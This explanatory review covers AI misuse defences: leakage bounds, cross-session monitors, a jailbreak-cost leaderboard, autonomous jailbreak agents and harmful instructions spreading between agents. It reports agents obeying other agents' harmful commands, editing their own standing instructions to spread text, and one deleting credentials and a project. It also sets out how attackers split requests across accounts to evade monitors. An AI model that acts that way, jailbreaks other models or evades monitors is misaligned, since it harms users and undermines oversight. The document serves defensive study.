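The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to an attacker who ends up nearly certain. With natural logarithms, going from 10% to 90% confidence scores 1.98, while going from 0.1% to 0.9% scores 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but the second attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues had small models question a larger one, with a filter checking both the questions and the answers. When Mistral 7B was the attacker, leakage per biology question averaged 0.95 with decomposition and 0.43 with an automated jailbreak. The filter also raised fewer flags for decomposition, averaging 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 per jailbreak, even though an attack typically took six exchanges. In chemistry, decomposition's advantage with Mistral 7B was small enough that it could have been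 due to chance.

The questions came from WMDP, a public set intended as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In tests for their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of a leading misuse data set of this kind without refusing. A high leakage score is much less alarming if the attacker could have asked for the information directly or learned it elsewhere.

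The same mathematics shows why preventing leakage makes a model less useful. Suppose a developer wants to keep the expected leakage below some limit, however an attacker divides his questions. The attacker may ask each question in a new session, so the developer can't rely on knowing what the model has already told him, and each answer must stay within its own share of the limit. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, in which the model gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. Here t is the leakage allowed per answer divided by the most that any one answer could leak.

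Suppose the limit is 0.5 over ten questions, or 0.05 each, and the most revealing answer could leak 0.5. Then t is 0.1, so the user gets nine blanks for every real answer. To guard against an attacker who asks a hundred questions, the developer would have to lower t to 0.01. This still assumes that the answers don't make one another more revealing. Innocent users who ask about the same subject get just as many blanks, because the mechanism can't distinguish them from attackers.

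The mechanism is only an illustration, and no company would sell such a chatbot. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any mechanism enforcing such a bound limits what innocent users can learn. Broadly, an innocent user can learn a lot only if what he wants to know is very different from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answers lead the attacker towards a harmless conclusion. The restriction would therefore hardly affect a baker, but it might make the model useless to a vaccine researcher.

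### Adding up suspicion

A less drastic approach is to answer most questions and track how suspicious they look together. Suppose a monitor estimates the probability that each request belongs to a harmful project, and blocks at 0.5. An attacker makes four requests that score 0.2 each. A monitor that scores each request separately lets them all through. A monitor that combines the scores as independent evidence gets 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59, and blocks the fourth request.

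Four innocent questions with the same scores also reach 0.59. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would let both the innocent user and the attacker through. Malicious and honest requests also overlap in practice. OpenAI reported in 2025 that people had used its models to seek remote jobs under false identities, and they had asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

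The attacker can also avoid the total by splitting his requests between sessions. If he makes two requests in each of two sessions that the monitor can't link, each session reaches only 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and passes.

Simple addition is also unfair to people who use a model often. At a score of just 0.05 per request, a user crosses the threshold on the fourteenth request. Addition wrongly treats the scores as independent. A nurse who asks forty questions about drug doses has one reason for asking all of them, so the fortieth question adds almost no new evidence about her. A good monitor has to judge whether the requests fit together into something harmful, which it can do only if it knows which requests to consider together.

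### Monitors with a memory

Sequential monitors reassess the whole conversation so far each time a request arrives. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe several, including one that looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability. They point out that such monitors have done well in tests where they could see the whole history containing the answers the attacker combined. If the attacker opens a new session, the monitor can no longer see that history.

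For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues gave the monitor a memory of each user across sessions. They began with Llama Guard 3, which classified one prompt at a time, and measured how often it rated a harmful prompt more suspicious than a harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard 3 scored 71% on ordinary jailbreaks but only 60% on the fragments of decomposed tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 89% and 76%.

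Storing only a user's most recent requests failed when attackers mixed in enough harmless questions to push out the suspicious ones. The researchers' better design stores up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and has a language model read them together. The score rose from 71% to 86% with Llama 3 70B, but only from 76% to 79% with the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard. This suggests that a longer memory helps mainly when the model is capable enough to recognise the pattern. Mixing in harmless questions still increased the number of false positives.

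Tracking each user's requests separately is of little use against an attacker with several accounts, so the 2026 system from Brown and colleagues compares requests from all users. A standard monitor scores how suspicious each request is, and the system groups the request with similar earlier ones from any account. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

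At a modest false positive rate, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within one session but only about a fifth of those split across accounts. The new monitor caught the cross-account attacks about 30% earlier. During two months of red-teaming, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts. Anthropic's Clio had exposed a network of spammers because they did much the same thing.

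These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. The researchers mixed the attacks with up to 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A popular service may have millions of harmless conversations for each attack. The researchers also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, although a real attacker might get the missing piece through another account. The harmless traffic came from ordinary coding and web tasks, so the tests show little about how the monitor would treat innocent people who want the same pieces as the attacker.

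Researchers disagree about what a monitor should store. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that, before classifying a new request, searches a bank of past requests for ones with a similar aim, even if they are worded differently. *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track what a user has already obtained instead of trying to infer intent. This requires the developer to have some idea in advance of which pieces are dangerous in combination.

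*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) marks where each test conversation becomes harmful and records whether a monitor raises the alarm early, on time or late. An alarm raised after the attacker has the last piece may help the provider ban him, but it comes too late to keep the answer from him.

### When the provider can't link the accounts

Sun and colleagues asked how well any monitor could do if the attacker used accounts that the provider could not link. Three accounts that each request one piece of a harmful task might belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat them alike. It can either block the requests, which is unfair to the strangers, or allow them, which lets the attack succeed.

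The provider may still have useful clues, such as the age of an account. If the innocent people who want these pieces mostly have long-standing accounts, while attackers use new ones, the provider can be stricter with new accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work against an attacker with a fixed plan and a single attempt. It stops working once the attacker can retry and learn from which requests get through. In one of their experiments, an attacker who learned this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed approach.

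They then tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, along with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of work. A policy was allowed to block no more than 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always within two.

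The limits already allow many mistakes, which is a reason not to relax them. If 2% of innocent requests involved one of the sensitive pieces, a policy at both limits would block about 0.51% of all innocent requests, or about 51,000 a day on a service that receives ten million of them daily.

*TwinGate* (2026) reports more hopeful results for traffic that a provider can't trace to users. Its defence matches requests by purpose, and it substantially outperformed earlier monitors in the paper's own tests. Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version on a harder problem. Recognising that several requests serve the same purpose doesn't show whether the same person will receive all the answers.

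### What linking costs

Providers can make disposable accounts harder to get by verifying customers' identities or payment details. Brown and colleagues (2025) suggest that banks' identity rules could serve as a model, and note that constant switching between accounts may look suspicious. A determined group could still buy or steal verified accounts.

Identity checks would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no suitable documents or bank card. Others would ask about an illness or a violent partner only if they could do so anonymously. A monitor that remembers past requests adds to the privacy risk, because a list of someone's 30 most suspicious requests may well contain the ones they would least like a stranger to read. A provider that keeps such lists has to protect them from thieves and its own staff.

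Linking also creates false positives when the provider connects the wrong people. Suppose it treats everyone on a university network as one user. Two students who each ask two homework questions scoring 0.2 would be safe separately, with a combined score of 0.36 each. Linked together, they reach 0.59, and each could lose access because of the other's questions.

Even a company that perfectly linked its customers' requests wouldn't see what they do elsewhere. When Jones and colleagues combined models to write flawed programs, Anthropic could have seen only requests for sound ones, because open-weight models made the harmful changes. An attacker could also divide the four requests from the earlier example between two companies, leaving each with a total of 0.36.

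Sharing lists of banned accounts wouldn't be enough to catch the attacker, because neither company would have had a reason to ban him. The companies would have to share information about customers whom nobody suspected. That would be far more intrusive than monitoring within one company, and it would still miss whatever he did with an open-weight model.

A provider controls the pieces of a task that its own models supply. Sun and colleagues suggest limiting customers to an authorised purpose or controlling how they can use the answers. For example, a company could reserve its most advanced help with hacking for verified security professionals. An attacker who needed that help would then have to pass verification, however many anonymous accounts they had. Such restrictions are practical only for abilities that few innocent people need, which excludes most of the ordinary programming that Claude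 contributed in the 2024 study.

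## Automated attackers and the cost of finding a jailbreak

An attacker who wants a model to answer an openly harmful request has to find a jailbreak first, and the search takes time and money. If software does the searching, the cost depends less on the attacker's skill and more on the price of sending requests. Evaluators can then compare models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one.

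FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, published such a comparison in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

### How FAR.AI searched

The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, public code and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team tried only a sample. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tested every model against the same 1,500 attacks.

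Each attack was a single message, sometimes followed by a scripted second message. Those with a follow-up were multi-turn, but no attack was adaptive, because the software sent the same follow-up whatever the model answered.

The 360 harmful requests included 72 from each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous in themselves, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain.

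Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that worked on fewer than four. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then ran those that worked on at least half of them on the full 72. With accurate judging, an attack with a true success rate of 75% had about a 97% chance of passing the first round, so this shortcut probably lost few good attacks.

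| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more reliably.

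Many of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok combine the same few techniques, so a single repair might stop a large number of them.

The security company F5 (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its monthly ranking for August. F5 sells AI security products, but its results agree with FAR.AI's, which makes it less likely that the gap comes from one team's choice of attacks.

### Why biology held

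None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. Part of the reason may be that the developer's systems blocked some requests before the model could answer. Timm and colleagues measured this blocking in a separate test, in which they sent all 360 requests ten times each without any jailbreak. The table shows the blocking rates, averaged over the two halves of the request set, beside the estimated cost of finding one jailbreak.

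| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | None found | 82% | None found | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

Google's systems blocked nearly every biological request and almost nothing else, and all of Gemini's universal jailbreaks were outside biology. In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave says developers started with biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He also thinks dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial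 uses.

But blocking can't explain everything. OpenAI's systems blocked only 1% of the chemical requests, yet no attack there became a universal jailbreak, so the model's own training or a later check must have stopped the attacks. Grok was cheapest to jailbreak in chemistry, although xAI blocked 39% of the undisguised requests. Anthropic blocked every request in all five domains.

A newer model is not always better protected. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, none of which worked on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

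### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok is an average. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on the random search, roughly $3,700, by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one and would stop there, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imaginary attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. Roughly,

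cost = price per request × combinations tried × requests per combination

The estimate also accounts for near-duplicates, because an attacker gains little from trying a slight variation of something that has just failed. This method produced the costs in the second table. Without quick screening, finding a jailbreak would cost much more, at $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini, depending on the domain.

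Changing the assumptions left the order of the models the same, but the order of the domains is less certain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI announced that a cyberattack jailbreak on Grok cost $24, making cyberattacks Grok's weakest domain. But cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed when ranked by the estimated cost of a first jailbreak. A company deciding where to strengthen its safeguards shouldn't rely on either domain ranking alone.

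The measure also mixes security with price. If two models were equally hard to jailbreak but one cost ten times as much per request, it would appear ten times as secure. An attacker using stolen access keys would pay nothing in either case. But the figures leave out the work of building FAR.AI's software and replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues therefore use the costs to compare models, not to estimate what an ordinary attacker would pay.

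Easy-to-find jailbreaks matter more after public release, because one person can find a jailbreak and share it with everyone else, who can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Someone blocked by one company's safeguards can also try another company's model, so FAR.AI argues that security depends on the least protected capable model available.

The cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't show how much capability an attacker gains from it. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. According to The Cognitive Revolution, researchers at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaking could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. Cheap jailbreaks may therefore be more useful to attackers than they used to be.

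The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating in November 2026 that considers both. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, the draft scores cyberattack jailbreaks from zero to three on capability gain, range of uses, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Capability gain limits the final rating, so a jailbreak that is very easy to find would still rate low if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

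### What a zero result means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't prove that none exists. If a share p of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random draws miss every one of them is

(1 − p)^1000

If p is 0.3%, that chance is about 5%, so FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations in its pool work. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three" because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of draws.

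A rate below 0.3% could still mean almost 300,000 jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. An attacker searching at random would need more than 330 tries on average to find one, and FAR.AI's $14,200 estimate follows from this reasoning. The estimate is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it can't show whether Claude is harder to jailbreak than GPT.

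The calculation covers only the random attacks. The expert's 500 attacks were not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a similar limit. They are still good evidence, because most of the same attacks worked on Grok.

Errors in judging could also hide jailbreaks. FAR.AI used AI judges and had its own staff check 600 answers. The judges counted 2% of failed attempts as successes, but they missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of the successes on every biology request, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the threshold in biology. Still, the zeros for Grok and Gemini in biology are less reliable than they look.

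The zeros for Claude and GPT are more reliable in this respect. The staff's check included 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, and after a second review they found no successful jailbreaks.

A test for universal jailbreaks also misses narrow ones, which may be all an attacker with a single goal needs. Fable 5 had returned to the market about two weeks before FAR.AI tested it, after a dispute over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow and non-universal, according to F5. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks could be zero even if such a jailbreak still worked.

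The models have also changed since July. By December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* had reported tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. The July results don't apply to these newer models, and new techniques could also break the older ones.

### Attackers that plan and adapt

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to decide what to try next. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can succeed against well-protected models where fixed attacks stop making progress. But each adaptive attack requires its own search against the live model, and running thousands of searches would have been too expensive.

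Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose a combination lock has four dials with ten positions each. Trying the 10,000 combinations in random order takes about 5,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, someone can set one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. The 0.3% limit assumes that each draw is independent of the others, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can learn from earlier attempts.

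Jailbreaking is messier than opening a lock, but the example suggests that developers can defend against it by making refusals less informative, so that a near miss looks like any other failure.

Adapting a jailbreak used to require either a skilled person or purpose-built software. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested whether ordinary AI models could do it. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before they answer, attacked nine target models with 70 harmful requests. The researchers gave each attacker written instructions and a goal, then let it hold a ten-turn conversation on its own. Three AI judges scored each answer from zero to five, and only a five counted as a success.

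The headline success rate was 97%, or 68 of the 70 requests succeeding at least once, but each request had 36 chances, one for every pairing of attacker and target. The rates for individual targets are more useful to a defender, although they still combine all four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%.

When the researchers sent the requests directly, the highest rate for any target was 4%, for DeepSeek-V3. The attacking models also had many more tries, so their planning doesn't explain all of the increase from 4% to 90%. Still, anyone who could write a short set of instructions could have run these attacks, and the attacking models no longer needed an expert to guide them.

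Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models makes the safeguards of earlier ones easier to defeat. Their results only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B, also a large reasoning model, did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan, and sometimes it became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

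Automated attackers do not need to be large models. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned through training to jailbreak much larger models. Specialised training may matter more than general ability.

Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to act as attackers. This would remove the easiest option for people using a company's service. It would do much less against someone running an open-weight model, who could remove that refusal along with the model's other refusals.

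X-Teaming, the most successful attack on GPT-5 in Zhang and colleagues' controlled tests, divides the work among several agents. Some plan and conduct the conversation, while others check its progress and help revise the approach. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, it used Qwen2.5 32B, a conventional model, for planning. Dividing the work can therefore make up for some of what an older model lacks.

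X-Teaming also turned its conversations into training data for safer models. An automated attacker can supply far more examples for refusal training than human red-teamers can. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI has taken a similar approach through self-play, in which models practise both attack and defence. But the training will mostly cover the kinds of attack the automated attacker discovers, so people still need to look for others.

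More recent testing suggests that persistent attacks are still a problem. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, launched a public tracker of safety results in December. iAfrica reports that the company found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

### How long an expert needs

Human experts adapt too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long they take to find jailbreaks. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two systems released six months apart. In one, an expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in ten minutes. The other required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies also describes attacks becoming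 more sophisticated as defences improve.

The comparison covers only two systems, so it can't separate progress over time from differences between companies. The UK AI Security Institute found large gaps among models released at about the same time, and attributes them mainly to how much effort each developer put into its defences. It found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested.

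Within a single model, the Institute's experts needed much more time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Open-weight models took about as little time to jailbreak as the less well-defended closed models.

Gleave more recently estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to break the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. Three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, so an expert might find a jailbreak for less than FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200, which applies only to someone who picks combinations at random.

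Gleave spent most of a decade doubting that anyone could make AI models reliably resist attack, but The Cognitive Revolution reports that he now thinks defenders have the advantage when attackers seek detailed, multi-turn help with harmful tasks. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating over a long answer without triggering any monitor. Gleave is less hopeful about defending against cyberattacks, since much of the work looks like ordinary programming.

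### A minimum standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published the first version of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker.

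Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on what users send, what the model answers and how it reasons. If Gleave could have only one layer, he would monitor the whole transcript and require the model to reason before answering. He says even a jailbroken model usually spells out the harmful plan in its reasoning. He is more cautious about relying on several monitors that read the same internal signals, because one weakness could defeat them all.

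FAR.AI believes the weaker developers could catch up using methods others have published. It also notes that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of testing and improvement, so a developer that starts this work only after release may leave its model exposed for months.

The standard doesn't measure false positives, since FAR.AI's tests contained no harmless requests. A model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain. Gleave ran into a false positive when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated it as a biology question and handed it to an older Claude model. Adding harmless questions from brewers, chemists and nurses to the test would show how much ordinary use a developer had given up to get its score.

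## Harmful instructions that spread between agents

Attackers can target teams of agents as well as use them to search for jailbreaks, as X-Teaming does. Companies now let agents divide up programming work, exchange files and keep notes for later. If one agent adopts a harmful instruction and repeats it in its messages, the agents that read them may adopt it too, without the attacker having to reach them directly.

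### The Agent Smith simulation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated this kind of spread among up to a million agents. Each agent ran on an open-weight model that can interpret images, usually LLaVA-1.5, and had its own personality and memory. In most tests the memory held the agent's last three exchanges and an album of ten images.

In each round, the software randomly paired the agents, with one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner picked an image from its album and asked about it. The answerer replied and saved the image in its own album, which dropped the oldest image when it was full. An ordinary image spread only when a questioner happened to pick it. The researchers altered one image so that questioners nearly always picked it and both agents in the pair then produced a preset harmful sentence.

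The researchers put the image in the album of one agent out of 256 and did not intervene again. In the easier of two versions of the test, 23% of the agents had produced the sentence by round 8, 94% by round 16 and over 99% by round 24. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds.

In the million-agent run, almost every agent had produced the sentence before round 32. To save computing time, the researchers started this run with copies in 1,024 albums, although the paper elsewhere describes a single starting agent. By the paper's formula, starting with one would have added about 14 rounds.

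The simulation counted only exact repetitions of the preset sentence, so it measured control over what agents wrote, not whether they could carry out a harmful task. Gu and colleagues also got agents to write commands that other software could execute, but the function behind the commands was a harmless placeholder.

### When spread dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of infectious disease:

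dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents carrying the image, and the left side is how fast that share changes per round. β is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to a clean partner. The factor (1 − c) is the chance that the partner is clean, and the division by two is there because only half the agents ask questions in any round. γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a round, for example because newer images have pushed it out of the album.

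The image keeps spreading if β is greater than 2γ, and the share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the image eventually disappears. The table shows one round with 10,000 agents, 100 of which initially carry the image.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the image on (β) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of losing it per round (γ) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New carriers | About 40 | About 15 |
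| Carriers that lose it | 10 | 20 |
| Carriers after one round | About 130 | About 95 |
| Long-run share of carriers | 75% | 0% |

The threshold is the point at which each carrier infects one other agent on average. Early on, a carrier infects β/2 agents per round and keeps the image for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it infects β/(2γ) agents. That is four agents in the first example and 0.75 in the second. A defender can lower this number by making agents talk less often, making each contact less likely to pass on an instruction, or clearing memories sooner. In the first example, halving the chance of transmission would still leave each carrier infecting two others. Also halving the time the image stays in memory would lower the number to one, and the spread would slowly die out.

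Smaller memories slowed the spread in the simulation. In one set of tests, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 from 78% to 54%. But the share still reached 90% by about round 23, compared with round 18 for the larger album. The equation treats the recovery rate γ as fixed, but an agent that receives a second copy of the image before losing the first stays infected for longer. Recovery therefore slows as the image becomes common, which is a reason to clear memories early.

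Misbehaviour is also an unreliable sign of infection. In some failed attacks, the image kept spreading while the agents carrying it stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. Anyone monitoring only the agents' answers would have wrongly concluded that the spread was ending.

In 2024 Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that met their threshold. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) tested one against the same attack. The defence finds and deletes the harmful images in the agents' albums. It brought the infection rate back to zero within two or three rounds, even when more agents were infected at the start.

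### Coordinators and unequal permissions

The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other and that all agents are equally easy to infect. Gu and colleagues partly tested the second assumption by running half the agents on a different model. Nearly all the agents on each model became infected, but the researchers had designed the image to work on both models. Mixing models gives little protection against an attacker who can prepare for each one.

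In many newer systems, a coordinating agent hands out tasks to others, so a model of random meetings describes them poorly. Suppose a coordinator talks to nine workers, which talk only to it, and each contact has a 30% chance of passing on a harmful instruction. An infected worker infects 0.3 others on average, while an infected coordinator infects 2.7. Although the average over all ten agents is 0.54, well below one, a single message that compromised the coordinator would probably spread to two or three workers. The coordinator therefore needs the strongest protection, and checking its outgoing messages is more useful than checking any one worker's.

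Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested the effect of restricting which agents could message each other. They gave six agents a shared programming project and instructed one of them to spread a belief, which was harmless in some tests (a love of whales) and harmful in others (that AI should dominate humans). The belief often spread when the first agent could message all the others, but far fewer agents adopted it when the first agent could message only one, which could then message the rest. The researchers had developed their messages on the unrestricted network, so an attacker who prepared for the restricted one might do better. The six agents also had equal roles, so the experiment doesn't show what a compromised coordinator could do.

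The permissions of compromised agents matter as much as their number, but the equation gives the same weight to an agent that can only read a calendar and one that can pay invoices. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in many current systems the agents share a machine, so an attacker who compromises one already has access to everything and gains little from spreading further. Spreading is more useful to the attacker when a company separates its agents, because the agent with valuable permissions may be reachable only through several others. Separation still helps the defender, because the instruction has to be passed on successfully at every step.

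A second experiment tested whether a harmful instruction could survive over many steps. Agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an instruction could last only if an agent saved it in a file. Each agent could edit the file that held its standing instructions, which the software loaded at the start of every session. Of the infected agents, 88% had the harmful text in that file, and those agents infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they didn't try to pass it on.

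As a rough rule for this setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that an instruction spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infecting each one. That takes two meetings if p is 55% and six if it is 17%. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions could therefore greatly reduce the spread, though it would also prevent legitimate edits.

### Trust between agents

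An agent may comply with a harmful request from another agent that it would refuse from a user. In the tests in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model ran a harmful command when another agent asked it to, without any jailbreak. The tests used the same agent design throughout, and the paper attributes the result to agents' trust in each other's messages.

How far an agent trusts a message may depend partly on how the software presents it. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' paired experiment, messages from other agents normally arrived where a user's messages would. When the researchers told the agents they had joined a social network, infection rates fell substantially, and one agent objected that it couldn't verify who was writing.

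*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examined 1,488 interaction chains and found that risk rose with the level of trust between agents. It criticises current systems for assuming trust without limiting it, and recommends recording how much each agent trusts another, for what purposes, and how an operator can withdraw that trust.

Agents that trusted nothing would be safe from one another but couldn't work together. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes instead that each agent rate incoming messages, keep a record of every sender's reliability, and decide whether to accept, reject or question each message. But a reliable agent keeps its good reputation for some time after an attacker compromises it, so a request that exceeds the sender's role should raise suspicion even if the sender has a good record.

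A simpler remedy is to label the messages between agents. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports that a 2024 labelling method significantly reduced the spread of planted instructions. The survey also describes AgentSafe, a 2025 system that verifies who sent a message and assigns security levels, so that one agent can't impersonate another or contact agents it has no authority to address.

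### Protecting each agent and protecting the whole

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Some warned agents convinced their infected partners to delete the harmful text. According to the Russian magazine Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), the researchers then tried more than 150 variants against the warning, and none infected more than one agent in the chain.

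*AgentWorm* (2026) tested written security rules against another self-spreading attack on four models, with less encouraging results. It judged the rules useful as one layer of protection but unreliable alone, because the model has to apply them with the same reasoning that the attack exploits, and the agent normally trusts the configuration file that the attack infects. The two studies' findings may be compatible, since the warned agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests had clean instructions when the harmful message arrived. A warning may help less once the harmful text is in the configuration.

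A model's resistance in one system is also weak evidence of its resistance in another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the belief in AI dominance in the programming project, but in the paired experiment both were vulnerable to instructions to take specific actions. Xakep reports that in one run Haiku deleted a directory of credentials and a software project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant. Even when the researchers put the harmful text in its standing instructions, it removed the text and warned its partner.

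Adding a separate classifier to each agent helps only partly. *PropGuard* (2026) compared four such classifiers with its own defence, which traces how harmful influence moves between agents over time. The classifiers stopped some attacks but did much worse than PropGuard, especially when the harmful material came from a tool or an agent's memory. Each classifier examined one message or agent at a time, so it could block a harmful answer but miss its source or other agents the source had already affected. The researchers were testing their own method and may have favoured it unintentionally, but the explanation fits the Agent Smith results, where agents could carry the image without misbehaving.

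The usual way of scoring defences can hide the most serious failures. *INFA-Guard* (2026) uses two measures, the share of agents that misbehave and the success of the system as a whole. For attacks through tools, a defence succeeds under the second measure if most agents resist. If nine agents refuse to send a confidential file and the tenth sends it, the defence has succeeded by that measure, even though the attacker has the file. A majority vote makes sense when agents answer a question together, but for harmful actions a company needs to know whether any agent with the necessary permission complied.

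### Spread outside the laboratory

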